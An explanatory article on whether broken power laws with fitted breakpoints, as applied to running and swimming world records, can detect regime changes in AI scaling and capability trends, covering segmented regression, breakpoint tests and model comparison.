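# Can a power law with a fitted breakpoint, as used on athletic records, detect regime changes in AI scaling curves?

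## What is a broken power law, and what would count as a regime change in AI?

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A broken power law joins two or more power laws end to end, with a different power on each side of the joint. In 2000, the physicists Sandra Savaglio and Vincenzo Carbone fitted power laws to world records in running and swimming. *Physics get physical* (Physics World, 2000) reported that they found a change in the power, which they attributed to the body switching from one energy supply to another. Forecasters now fit similar broken lines to data on artificial intelligence, hoping that a bend will reveal a change in whatever drives progress, though inferring that change from a bend takes more steps than it seems to.

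### Power laws and breakpoints

Suppose x is the computing power that goes into training a model and y is the model's error. A power law connects them by

y = b·x^(−c)

where c, the exponent, sets how steeply y falls as x grows, and b is the value of y at x = 1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −c.

If b = 8 and c = 0.5, the formula gives y = 8, 0.8 and 0.08 at x = 1, 100 and 10,000. On ordinary axes, these points lie on a curve that falls steeply and then flattens near zero. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step means multiplying by ten, they lie on a straight line that drops one step for every two steps to the right. The exponent is the ratio of those steps, one divided by two. A straight line on logarithmic axes does not prove that a curve is a power law, because many other curves also look straight over a short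 range.

A breakpoint is the value of x at which the exponent changes. With the breakpoint at d, the two-segment formula is

y = b·x^(−c₁) for x up to d

y = b·d^(c₂−c₁)·x^(−c₂) for x beyond d

The factor d^(c₂−c₁) is there only to make the two pieces meet. On logarithmic axes, the broken law is two straight lines with a corner between them. Fitting such lines while also estimating where they join is called segmented regression. If the exponent in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.25 at x = 100, then y at x = 10,000 is 0.25 instead of 0.08. The broken law has four constants to estimate (b, c₁, c₂ and d), while the plain one has two.

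Real transitions may be gradual, and a smoothly broken power law allows for this by replacing the sharp corner at the breakpoint with a curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for neural networks, with an extra constant for each break that sets how sharp the bend is.

### Two kinds of AI data

Scaling curves come from experiments in which a researcher trains a set of comparable models, varying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or the compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training). The vertical axis usually shows loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. Loss typically falls as a power law when any of these inputs grows, though Caballero and colleagues point out that performance on particular tasks is harder to predict and sometimes gets worse before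 it gets better. The researcher chooses the values of x, which matters most for finding breaks. If the curve seems to bend, they can train more models near the bend, repeat runs to measure the noise, and change one ingredient at a time to find the cause.

Nobody has that control over a frontier series, which plots the best capability score to date against release date, with one point for each new record. Companies choose when to release models, and they usually change the size, data and training method together between releases. Such a series is also short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and only 17 of them had set a record.

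Two measures supply most of the frontier series that forecasters use. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They assign each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the model's score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They estimated all the constants at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, the scale can include models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The calculation doesn't use dates, but the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight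 line over time.

The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time human experts need to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve to the chance of success at each task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so analysts fit a line to their logarithms.

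On a date axis, the fitted lines are not strictly power laws. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but a date has no natural zero, so its logarithm depends on an arbitrary starting date. A straight line fitted to the ECI means a constant number of points gained per year, and one fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon means a constant doubling time. A breakpoint in either line is a date when the pace changed. The segmented regression is the same as for a broken power law and has most of the same problems.

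The choice of vertical scale can also create a false breakpoint. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate is a straight line in logarithms but a sharply rising curve in minutes, so a broken line fitted to the raw minutes would show a breakpoint even though the doubling time never changed. The ECI is open to a milder form of this problem, since its units come from a statistical model rather than a direct measurement such as time. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would leave a straight line straight, but a different assumption about how capability turns into test scores could bend it. The rough agreement between the two measures is somewhat reassuring. Ho and colleagues found that a linear function of their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

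### Smooth fits, and how to score them against broken ones

A smooth fit is a single formula without breakpoints. It can be straight, but it can also bend, which causes most of the difficulty.

The most important smooth fit for scaling curves is a power law plus a constant, y = a + b·x^(−c). The constant a is the irreducible loss, the level below which scaling cannot push the error. On logarithmic axes the curve starts out nearly straight and flattens as it nears a, even though the underlying process stays the same. Other smooth candidates add a flat stretch at the start, where the model is still guessing at random, or follow an S-shaped path from the random-guess level down to the irreducible loss.

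The broken law from the example above can be compared with a power law plus a constant, y = 0.208 + 7.79·x^(−0.56), chosen to agree with it at three points.

| x | Plain power law | Broken at x = 100 | Power law plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

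A researcher with measurements at x = 1, 100 and 10,000 could not tell the last two columns apart. Measuring one more model at x = 1,000 would distinguish them, if the noise is much smaller than the gap between 0.45 and 0.37. Without that measurement, the researcher has two forecasts for x = 1,000,000, one more than twice the other.

Frontier series have their own list of smooth fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries six of them, with t for time in years:

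- a straight line, a + b·t
- a line with a slowly growing slope, a + t·(b + c·ln t)
- a quadratic, a + b·t + c·t²
- a power of time, a + b·(t + t₀)^p with p above 1
- an exponential, a + b·e^(ct)
- a hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀

The same analysis also includes two fits that allow a break. One is a line with an estimated breakpoint. The other is a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for all other models. The power-of-time fit in the analysis is a smooth accelerating curve and is unrelated to a broken power law, despite the similar name.

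Adding constants to a formula almost always brings it closer to the data, so closeness alone would favour the more complicated curve nearly every time. Two common scores correct for this. Write L for the likelihood, meaning how probable the observed data are if the fitted curve is right, k for the number of constants and n for the number of data points. Then

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

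and the lower score wins. Each extra constant costs 2 points in AIC and ln n points in BIC, which makes BIC the stricter of the two once there are eight or more data points. A frontier series of 17 points gives ln n of about 2.8. A broken line has two more constants than a straight one, so it has to improve the likelihood term by more than 4 points to win on AIC and by about 5.7 to win on BIC.

Both scores are relative. They rank the curves that somebody thought to enter, and the best of a poor field still comes first.

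### Three claims that are easy to run together

When someone reports a break in AI progress, they may mean any of three things, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

1. The curve bends. A single straight line, on whichever axes suit the data, does worse than something whose slope varies.
2. A corner describes the bend better than a smooth curve does.
3. The corner marks a regime change, that is, a change in the process that produces the data.

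If a broken line beats a straight line on AIC, that is evidence only that the curve bends, since a quadratic or an exponential might also have beaten the straight line. Epoch AI used this kind of comparison to date a speed-up in the ECI to April 2024, and stated that it had not tried a smooth exponential. To show that there is a corner, an analyst has to fit smooth curves as well and find that they do worse than the broken line. A close fit by the broken form is not enough, because a broken power law with enough segments can follow any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues note of their own formula.

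A curve fit alone cannot establish a regime change. That requires evidence from outside the curve. In sport, this means measurements of how the body supplies energy in short and long races. In AI, it means an experiment that removes the suspected cause and checks whether the corner disappears, or at least a record of what developers changed and when. A corner can also come from a change in how performance is measured. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two sets of models largely overlapped. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

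A regime change can also happen without producing a corner in the curve. For example, if AI systems gradually took over AI research, the change might show up as a long, smooth curve. A method that detects only corners could miss it or place a breakpoint at an arbitrary date in the middle.

### Why forecasters care

Broken and smooth fits can be nearly identical over past data but diverge soon after the last data point. A broken line continues at its latest slope, a quadratic or an exponential keeps getting steeper, and a hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date. A curve that levels off is no safer to extrapolate. METR declines to fit a logistic curve (an S-shape with a ceiling) to time horizons partly because small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings.

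Even when the segments are all straight lines, a forecast depends heavily on where the last one begins. METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. A forecaster has a reason to use the 89-day figure if they think the trend broke at the start of 2024, but not if they think it accelerated smoothly or that there was a run of lucky releases.

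Safety policy has also begun to depend on such judgements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research, which involves measuring progress, establishing a baseline trend, and determining whether a new model breaks it. The AI company Anthropic already has a threshold of this type in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as applying when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research (a change in slope) and AI is plausibly the cause.

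Even the change in slope is hard to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. An increase near 1.1 times would barely bend the curve, while one near 2.9 would be well past the threshold.

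## What did a fitted breakpoint find in running and swimming records?

Running records suit this method better than AI data do. Race distances are fixed, timing is accurate to a fraction of a second, and athletes have competed over many of the same distances for a century. Savaglio and Carbone found that average speed in these records falls steeply with race time up to about two and a half minutes, and less than half as steeply after that. This change in slope is large enough to reproduce with only four records. The time at which it occurs is much less certain, because none of the men's races they analysed lasts between 132 and 206 seconds.

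### One power law for every distance

In 1906, the engineer Arthur Kennelly proposed a single power law in which race time grows as distance to the power 9/8, so doubling the distance multiplies the time by 2.18. According to *A minimal power model for human running performance*, Kennelly's formula is off by up to 9% for races between 100 m and 50 miles.

Riegel (1981), in *Athletic Records and Human Endurance*, fitted the same kind of formula to several sports, but only for efforts lasting between 3.5 and 230 minutes. For men's running from 1,500 m to the marathon, the exponent was 1.077. Below three or four minutes, the points deviated from the straight line, and Riegel excluded those races as involving "transient body processes". Riegel therefore noticed a bend but fitted only the longer efforts and did not estimate the breakpoint.

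Just before the breakpoint study, *Power laws and athletic performance* (Katz and Katz, 1999) again fitted a single power law, T = c·Dⁿ, where T is the record time and D the distance. It used men's records from 100 m to 10 km, for years between 1925 and 1995. The power n was about 1.1 and drifted slightly downward over the years. *A novel use of power laws* (Katz, 1999), a summary for a mailing list, reports an R² of 0.999, meaning that the line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of time. The remaining errors formed a pattern along the line that stayed nearly the same for 70 years, which is a sign that a straight line is the wrong shape. Katz and Katz attributed the pattern to the way an athlete's available energy, aerobic and anaerobic, varies with the length of the effort.

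In the same work, a break appears or disappears depending on the analyst's choice of curve. The constant c sets the overall level of the times, so it falls as records improve. Two versions of the abstract summarise the same seventy years of records. In the version Katz circulated, c follows a steep straight line until 1970, then changes suddenly to a much shallower one. The version the journal published describes c over the whole period with a single quadratic.

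Single power laws still appeared after 2000. *Universality, limits and predictability of gold-medal performances at the Olympic Games* (2012) estimated the ultimate limit for each men's running event and fitted those limits with a single power law in distance, with an exponent of 1.10 ± 0.02.

### Why speed shows the bend

Savaglio and Carbone plotted average speed against record time, where Katz and Katz had plotted time against distance. If time τ grows as dⁿ, then the average speed u = d/τ follows

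u = b·τ^(−β), with β = 1 − 1/n

so β takes the place of the exponent c in the general formula for a power law. Since n is only slightly above 1, β is a small number, and a modest change in n makes a large proportional change in β. Statisfaction's *Power-laws*, a post on a statistics blog, works this through. The author had first plotted time against distance and seen one line with a power of 1.11. The two regimes in the 2000 study correspond to powers of 1.20 and 1.08, which differ by about a tenth and are hard to tell apart by eye. As values of β they are 0.165 and 0.072, and the steeper line is more than twice as steep as the other.

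Plotting speed instead of distance against time makes the bend visible but adds no evidence for it. On logarithmic axes, log u = log d − log τ, so the change subtracts log τ from every point. This lowers the slope of both segments by 1, from 0.835 and 0.928 to −0.165 and −0.072, and does not move the breakpoint. The difference between the slopes remains 0.093, and each record's residual from the fitted line is unchanged. By contrast, the choice between plotting AI time horizons in minutes or as logarithms can create or remove a bend.

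A power law can fit the records with an R² of 0.999 and still miss a real bend. Nearly all the variation in race times comes from longer races taking longer, which any sensible formula captures. A single power law drawn through the 1999 men's records for 200 m and the marathon predicts 116 seconds for 1,000 m, but the actual record was 132 seconds. A best-fitting line would spread the error over more events without removing it.

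### The broken fit of 2000

*Scaling in athletic world records* (Savaglio and Carbone, 2000), a one-page paper in Nature, uses the men's running records for 11 events as they stood in November 1999. Four are short races (200, 400, 800 and 1,000 m) and seven are long ones (1,500 m, the mile, 3, 5 and 10 km, the marathon and the one-hour run). The women's data cover the same events except the one-hour run. The swimming data cover distances from 50 m to 1,500 m.

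Savaglio and Carbone left out the 100 m because the standing start has too much effect on its average speed. The records support this, since the 100 m record of 9.79 seconds is an average of 10.21 metres per second, slower than the 10.35 of the 200 m record. Including the 100 m would have made speed rise with race time before falling. They kept the 200 m, although the start must also slow it somewhat.

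They then fitted a broken power law by chi-squared minimisation. This means adjusting the constants until the squared gaps between the data and the curve, each scaled by its expected error, add up to the smallest possible total. The breakpoint was one of the constants, so the fit chose the break time as well as the slopes. Savaglio and Carbone obtained these values for 1999:

| Records | Exponent, short races | Exponent, long races | Break |
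|---|---|---|---|
| Men's running | 0.165 ± 0.008 | 0.072 ± 0.003 | 2 min 33 s ± 21 s |
| Women's running | 0.175 ± 0.008 | 0.071 ± 0.004 | 2 min 50 s ± 20 s |
| Men's swimming | 0.123 ± 0.010 | 0.043 ± 0.012 | 2 min 13 s ± 33 s |
| Women's swimming | 0.112 ± 0.010 | 0.030 ± 0.011 | 2 min 24 s ± 35 s |

In men's running, doubling the race time lowers speed by about 11% before the break and about 5% after it. In all four sets, the two exponents differ by several times their margins of error. The men's long-race exponent also matches Riegel's, whose power of 1.077 converts to a β of 0.072.

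The break times are much less precise than the slopes, especially in swimming. Freestyle has only six standard distances from 50 m to 1,500 m, so each swimming fit probably estimated four constants from six points.

Savaglio and Carbone interpreted the break as the switch from anaerobic energy supply, which works without oxygen and dominates in sprints, to the aerobic supply that sustains long races. They also wrote that the two regimes "separate abruptly" and that there are two of them "and no more". Neither claim follows from the fit, because they reported no comparison with a smooth curve and their data stop at the marathon, which takes a little over two hours. Riegel had seen the line bend again beyond 230 minutes, and suggested that exhaustion or a shortage of world-class competitors at those distances might be the cause.

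Broken power laws for running predate the 2000 study. Emig and Adam (2024), in *Evolution of World Running Record Performances for Men and Women*, trace one to a 1959 paper by Frederik. They consider its breakpoint too early, presumably because the fit included races shorter than 1,000 m. The same objection could apply to the 2000 study, whose short segment begins at 200 m.

### The same fit by hand

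Two men's records from each side of the break, as of November 1999, are enough to recover the main result.

| Event | Time (s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 19.32 | 10.352 |
| 1,000 m | 131.96 | 7.578 |
| 1,500 m | 206.00 | 7.282 |
| Marathon (42,195 m) | 7,542 | 5.595 |

The exponent between two records is the fall in the logarithm of speed divided by the rise in the logarithm of time:

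short races: ln(10.352/7.578) ÷ ln(131.96/19.32) = 0.3119 ÷ 1.9214 = 0.162

long races: ln(7.282/5.595) ÷ ln(7,542/206.00) = 0.2635 ÷ 3.6004 = 0.073

Both agree with the published exponents to within their margins. The lines through the two pairs are

ln u = 2.8179 − 0.16235·ln t

ln u = 2.3753 − 0.07320·ln t

and they cross where ln t = 0.4426 ÷ 0.08915 = 4.96, which is t = 143 seconds. The published break, 153 ± 21 seconds, comfortably includes that value. At 143 seconds, a record-breaking runner would have covered about 1,070 m.

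The men's break falls in a gap between the two closest events, the 1,000 m at 132 seconds and the 1,500 m at 206 seconds, so it is only the point where the two fitted lines meet when extended. The women's break at 170 seconds falls between the same two events, for which the women's records were 149 and 230 seconds. In swimming, the break corresponds to roughly 300 m, and there is no standard event between 200 m and 400 m.

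The records are therefore convincing evidence that the curve bends, but they provide very little evidence about whether it has a corner. A curve that turned gradually inside the gap, while still meeting both lines at the gap's edges, would differ from the corner by at most about 0.6% in speed, or roughly one second over 1,070 m. Savaglio told Physics World that she would love extra data points at 600 m and 2,500 m to confirm the findings. On the fitted lines, those races would take about 72 seconds and six minutes, so they would improve the slope estimates but add no data inside the gap. A well-contested 1,200 m race would be more useful because it should take about 162 seconds, which is inside the gap.

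Because the two lines meet at a shallow angle, a small change in one record moves the crossing point a long way. If the 1,000 m record were 1% slower, the break calculated by hand would fall at 131 seconds, and if it were 1% faster, the break would fall at 159 seconds. The 1,000 m is not an Olympic event, so its record could easily be 1% slower than the best runners could run.

### How the break moved over eighty years

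Savaglio and Carbone repeated the running fit for earlier dates, adding the marathon from 1959 onwards. They gave error margins of between 0.002 and 0.014 for the exponents at every date, but gave margins for the break times only in the 1999 fit.

| Year | Men's break (min) | Women's break (min) | Men's exponents (short, long) | Women's exponents (short, long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 3.52 | – | 0.175, 0.073 | – |
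| 1929 | 3.87 | – | 0.168, 0.072 | – |
| 1939 | 3.91 | – | 0.163, 0.077 | – |
| 1949 | 3.45 | – | 0.159, 0.079 | – |
| 1959 | 3.33 | – | 0.157, 0.077 | – |
| 1969 | 2.96 | – | 0.169, 0.069 | – |
| 1979 | 3.22 | 3.42 | 0.161, 0.070 | 0.175, 0.079 |
| 1989 | 3.21 | 3.03 | 0.158, 0.071 | 0.181, 0.069 |
| 1999 | 2.55 | 2.83 | 0.165, 0.072 | 0.175, 0.071 |

Savaglio and Carbone concluded that the transition had been "consistently evident since athletics records began". This is a fair summary of the bend itself, because the men's exponents barely change in eighty years and the short-race value is at least about twice the long-race value at every date.

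The men's break time, by contrast, ranges from 3.91 minutes in 1939 to 2.55 minutes in 1999, a difference of 82 seconds. Every value before 1999 is above the 150–170 seconds that the paper gives as its main result. In 1929 and 1939, the break came slightly later than the 1,500 m record time of the day, so that race was on the short side of the break, but by 1999 it was on the long side.

The largest drop in the published break between neighbouring dates, about 40 seconds, came between 1989 and 1999. In the hand calculation, the lines for the 1989 records (19.72 seconds for 200 m, 132.18 for 1,000 m, 209.46 for 1,500 m and 7,610 for the marathon) cross at 173 seconds, 30 seconds later than in 1999. Changing only the 1,500 m record to its 1999 value, an improvement of three and a half seconds, lowers the crossing to 140 seconds. A fit to all 11 events depends less on any single record, but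 the published break moved further than this over the same decade.

If the earlier break times were about as uncertain as the one for 1999, the drop since 1989 could easily be chance. The full 82-second difference is harder to attribute to chance, though it compares the two most extreme of nine estimates. Improvements that came at different times in different events could explain that difference without any change in how the body supplies energy.

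### The dates of the records

A year later, Carbone and Savaglio, in *Scaling laws and forecasting in athletic world records* (2001), reported the same break at 150–170 seconds for both men and women, with similar values in swimming. They described this as the first time anyone had clearly found the characteristic time "in physical terms". They also found that record improvements since 1900 do not follow a Poisson process, in which events occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate.

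This second analysis resembles the AI frontier series more than the breakpoint fit does, because it uses the dates of records. In the breakpoint fit, the horizontal axis is race time, and all the points come from the same moment in history.

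## How is a breakpoint estimated, and how is its existence tested?

The fit that put the men's running break at 153 seconds would have produced a break time even if the records had followed a single power law. Estimating where a breakpoint lies is therefore separate from testing whether one exists. A computer can find the best position quickly, but testing is harder because the search also picks up chance patterns that look significant in an ordinary test.

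### Searching for the best position

For a broken power law, let x and y be the logarithms of the two measured quantities, so that each segment is straight. For a frontier series, x is simply the date. A single equation can then describe two joined lines:

y = a + b·x + d·max(0, x − m)

Here m is the breakpoint, b is the slope before it and d is the change in slope (b and d had other meanings in the power-law formulas). The last term, which statisticians call a hinge, is zero up to m and then changes by d for every unit of x, so the slope after the breakpoint is b + d. The two lines meet at m because the hinge is zero there. If d is zero, the equation is a single straight line.

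Least squares, the standard method for fitting lines, cannot solve for m directly because m sits inside the max. But once the analyst fixes m, the hinge is just another column of numbers, and ordinary least squares gives the best a, b and d in one step. This suggests a simple procedure, the grid search:

1. Choose a range of candidate breakpoints that leaves some data on each side.
2. For each candidate m, compute the hinge and fit a, b and d by least squares.
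3. Record the sum of squared errors.
4. Keep the m with the smallest sum, along with its a, b and d.

In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2015) applied this to the economic dispute over whether growth slows once government debt passes some share of GDP. Using US data from 1792 to 2009, Hansen tried every debt level from 10% to 70% of GDP in steps of 0.1 percentage points and found the smallest squared error at 43.8%. The fitted line sloped slightly upward below that level and downward above it.

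A plot of squared error against m shows how precisely the break can be located. The estimate is precise if the error rises steeply on both sides of the best m, but if the error stays nearly flat over a wide range, many breakpoints fit about equally well.

### Muggeo's iterative method

The most direct tool for this job is segmented, an R package by the statistician Vito Muggeo. His paper on the package (Muggeo, 2008) gives two reasons not to rely on a grid search. The search becomes slow with several breakpoints, since 100 possible positions give 161,700 ways to place three breaks. It can also make the slopes look too certain, because the regression at the chosen m treats m as if it had been known in advance.

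Muggeo's method starts from a guess and improves it. The program splits the data at the guess and fits a line to each side, without forcing the lines to meet. If the guess is wrong, there is usually a vertical gap between them. Write g for the distance by which the right-hand line lies below the left-hand one at the guess, and d for the right-hand slope minus the left-hand one. The next guess is

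new m = old m + g/d

which is the point where the two lines cross. The program then splits the data at the new m, fits again, and stops when the gap is close to zero.

For the four men's running records in the hand calculation, the search can start from a guess of 180 seconds, or ln t = 5.193. At that point, the line through the two long races is 0.0204 above the line through the two short ones, so g is negative. Dividing g by the slope difference of 0.0892 gives a change of −0.229, which lowers the guess to ln t = 4.96, or 143 seconds. The new guess still separates the two short races from the two long ones, so another round would give the same result and the search ends.

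With noisier data, the method can stop at a breakpoint that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Muggeo originally advised starting from several different guesses and comparing the results. The package now does something similar automatically, refitting the line to random resamples of the data (ten by default) to escape poor solutions (Muggeo, 2026, *Regression Models with Break-Points / Change-Points Estimation (with Possibly Random Effects)*). A gap that remains large when the search ends suggests that a broken line may be the wrong shape.

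By default, the package requires only two observations in each segment, which matters for short series. In a frontier series, two record-setting models are enough to form a new trend.

### Joined and unjoined segments

The hinge equation assumes that the lines meet at m. Fitting a separate line on each side of m instead allows a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. Economists often fit breaks this way, and R has another package, strucchange, that does it. In AI, a jump would mean that capability rose by a fixed amount at once, while a break where the lines meet would mean that only the rate of improvement changed.

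Requiring the two fitted lines to meet at the break has a large effect on how precisely the break can be located. Hidalgo, Lee and Seo (2017), in *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models*, studied the case where the true lines meet but the analyst doesn't require the fitted lines to. With n data points, the error in the breakpoint then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), compared with 1/n^(1/2) for a joined fit. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data with the unjoined fit and four times as much with the joined one.

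An unjoined fit locates the break less precisely because the two lines are almost equal near the point where they meet. If it misplaces the break by a small distance h, only the points within that distance are assigned to the wrong line. There are about n·h of them, each with a squared error of order h², so the total misfit is of order n·h³. In a joined fit, the same mistake pushes the lines away from the data over their whole length, and the misfit is of order n·h². Misfit below some fixed size can't be distinguished from noise, so the error in the break's location is of order n^(-1/3) for the unjoined fit and n^(-1/2) for the joined fit.

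If there is a jump, unjoined lines locate the break much better, because the points near it are clearly on one line or the other. The error in the estimated location then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A joined fit would have to represent the jump as a change of slope.

An analyst therefore gains a lot from knowing whether the lines meet. In 2015, Hansen knew of no way to test this and assumed that they did. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a test that uses simulated data to compute its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the lines do meet).

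### Why the ordinary test fails

Testing for a break means testing whether d is zero. A user of the segmented package asked for a p-value for the breakpoint itself. Muggeo (2012), in *Interpretation of davies.test() in segmented package*, replied that the hypothesis to test is that the left and right slopes are equal, and that testing whether a breakpoint equals zero is meaningless.

If the analyst knows m in advance, they can divide the estimate of d by its standard error and look up the result in an ordinary table. This would be legitimate for a date such as the day a company first released a new kind of model, as long as nobody chose that date by looking at the scores.

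The ordinary test of d is not valid when m is estimated from the data. If d is zero, m disappears from the equation, and every value of m gives the same straight line. The standard theory assumes that each constant has a true value for the estimate to approach, and here m has none. The program still tries every candidate split and keeps the one that gives the strongest apparent evidence that d is not zero. Even when the data are only noise around a straight line, some split will usually look fairly good. According to Muggeo, the ordinary test then gives false alarms three to five times as often as it should, so a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would report a break in 15% to 25% of unbroken data sets.

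The effect on the significance threshold is large. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, simulated how big a test statistic has to be when the analyst takes the largest value over many candidate dates. These are the thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate:

| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
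| One date, fixed in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 70% of the data | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% of the data | 9.71 | 12.80 |

In an ordinary table, a test statistic of 8.68 for one coefficient has a p-value of about 0.003. If the break date was found by searching the middle 70% of the data, the correct p-value is 0.05. The ordinary p-value is also too low when an analyst tests only the date where a plot seems to bend, because choosing that date by eye is an informal search.

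### Correcting for the search

Muggeo's package offers a test that the statistician Robert Davies developed for this kind of problem. The analyst chooses K fixed candidate breakpoints and computes the ordinary test statistic S for d at each one. Let M be the largest of these values, and let V be the total of the changes in S from each candidate to the next, ignoring signs. The one-sided p-value is then at most about

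Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2)/√(8π)

where Φ(−M) is the ordinary p-value at the best candidate, and the rest is a correction for having searched. The correction grows with V, since a statistic that swings up and down gives chance more opportunities to produce a high peak. For a two-sided test, the analyst uses the largest absolute value and doubles the result.

Suppose S rises from 0.5 to 2.5 as the candidate breakpoint moves along the series, then falls to 1.5, so M is 2.5 and V is 2 + 1 = 3. The ordinary two-sided p-value would be 0.012, but Davies's formula gives 2 × (0.0062 + 0.0263) = 0.065, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

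The formula assumes that S follows a normal distribution at each candidate, which is a good approximation only in large samples. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the test to linear models where the analyst must also estimate the amount of noise, and the package uses this version for small samples. R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope* recommends running the test on a model fitted with lm, R's linear-model function. If the analyst fits the same line with the more general function glm, the package uses the large-sample approximation instead, which gives p-values that are too small when data are few. Using glm on a 17-point frontier series could therefore make a break look more significant.

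Economists more often use supremum F tests, which take the largest test statistic over all candidate dates and compare it with thresholds like those in Andrews's table. The table assumes a large sample, and Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, also lists the condition that the explanatory variables be stationary, meaning that they fluctuate without a long-term trend. Calendar time fails this condition because dates only increase. The table also doesn't cover the joined hinge. The thresholds help show how much searching over dates matters, but they are at best a rough guide for a line fitted to AI scores over time.

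In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables change slowly or when the amount of noise varies across the data. They recommend simulating new thresholds for each data set.

Hansen's method for the joined hinge does this by creating many data sets that resemble the real one but have no break:

1. Fit a straight line to the real data and keep the residuals, which are the gaps between the points and the line.
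2. Multiply each residual by a fresh random number from a normal distribution. The result is a new set of noise with no break in it.
3. Fit both a straight line and a broken line to the new data, searching for the best m as before, and record how much the broken line reduces the squared error.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated data sets in which the improvement was at least as large as in the real data.

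Every simulated data set goes through the same search as the real one, so the comparison is fair. Multiplying each residual in its original position also preserves any tendency for the noise to be larger in some places. The method still assumes that the errors are independent.

In the debt data, the broken line improved the fit by 5.66 on Hansen's scale, short of the 7.1 threshold for a 10% false alarm rate. In data simulated without a break, the improvement was at least as large 15% of the time. Hansen therefore could not reject a straight line. Hansen could not rule out a break either, because in further simulations the test detected a change in slope as large as the estimated one only about 70% of the time, even with 218 observations.

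The same example shows why AIC does little to prevent false breaks. Hansen's figure of 5.66 corresponds to an improvement of 5.6 in the likelihood term. AIC selects a broken line when the improvement exceeds 4, so it would have selected one here, although unbroken data produce an improvement this large about one time in seven. BIC would have required an improvement of 10.8 and selected the straight line. But BIC's threshold falls with the number of observations, and with 17 data points it is only 5.7. The right threshold varies from one data set to another, but 5.7 is probably too low for a search over m in so short a series.

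BIC is more naturally used to decide how many breaks to include. Muggeo does not consider Davies's test useful for this and suggests fitting lines with zero, one, two or more breaks and keeping the number with the lowest BIC. The current package does this automatically, then removes any break where the change in slope is not significant. It permits up to eight breaks in 20 data points, a model with 18 constants, so an analyst with a short series should set a much lower maximum. Muggeo also recommends using knowledge of the underlying mechanism to choose the number, which is hard in AI because the mechanism is usually what the analyst wants to discover.

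### A significant break may be a curve

All these tests compare a broken line with a straight one, so a small p-value, like a lower AIC for the broken line, is evidence that the trend bends but not that it changes abruptly at one point. Even the evidence for a bend depends on the assumptions about the noise.

Another test from Muggeo's package, described in *Testing with a nuisance parameter present only under the alternative* (Muggeo, 2016), avoids the search for m. The analyst computes a hinge at each of several evenly spaced breakpoints, ten by default, averages the hinges into one fixed curve, and tests whether the data depart from a straight line in the direction of that curve. Because the test doesn't select a best m, an ordinary table gives the right p-value. D'Angelo (2024), in *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies*, simulated a version of this test for sudden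 jumps in level, using 20 to 50 data points, and found false alarm rates between 4.2% and 5.4% for a nominal 5%. For the largest jump in the simulations, the detection rate rose from 43% with 20 points to 81% with 50.

A short calculation shows what the averaged curve looks like for changes in slope. If x runs from 0 to 1 and the candidate breakpoints cover the same range evenly, the average of max(0, x − m) over all m is

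∫₀ˣ (x − m) dm = x²/2

This average is a parabola, so a test for a break that uses it is almost identical to a test of whether a quadratic fits better than a straight line. According to Muggeo's manual, this test is more likely than Davies's to detect a single break, which makes sense because a line with one corner resembles a parabola.

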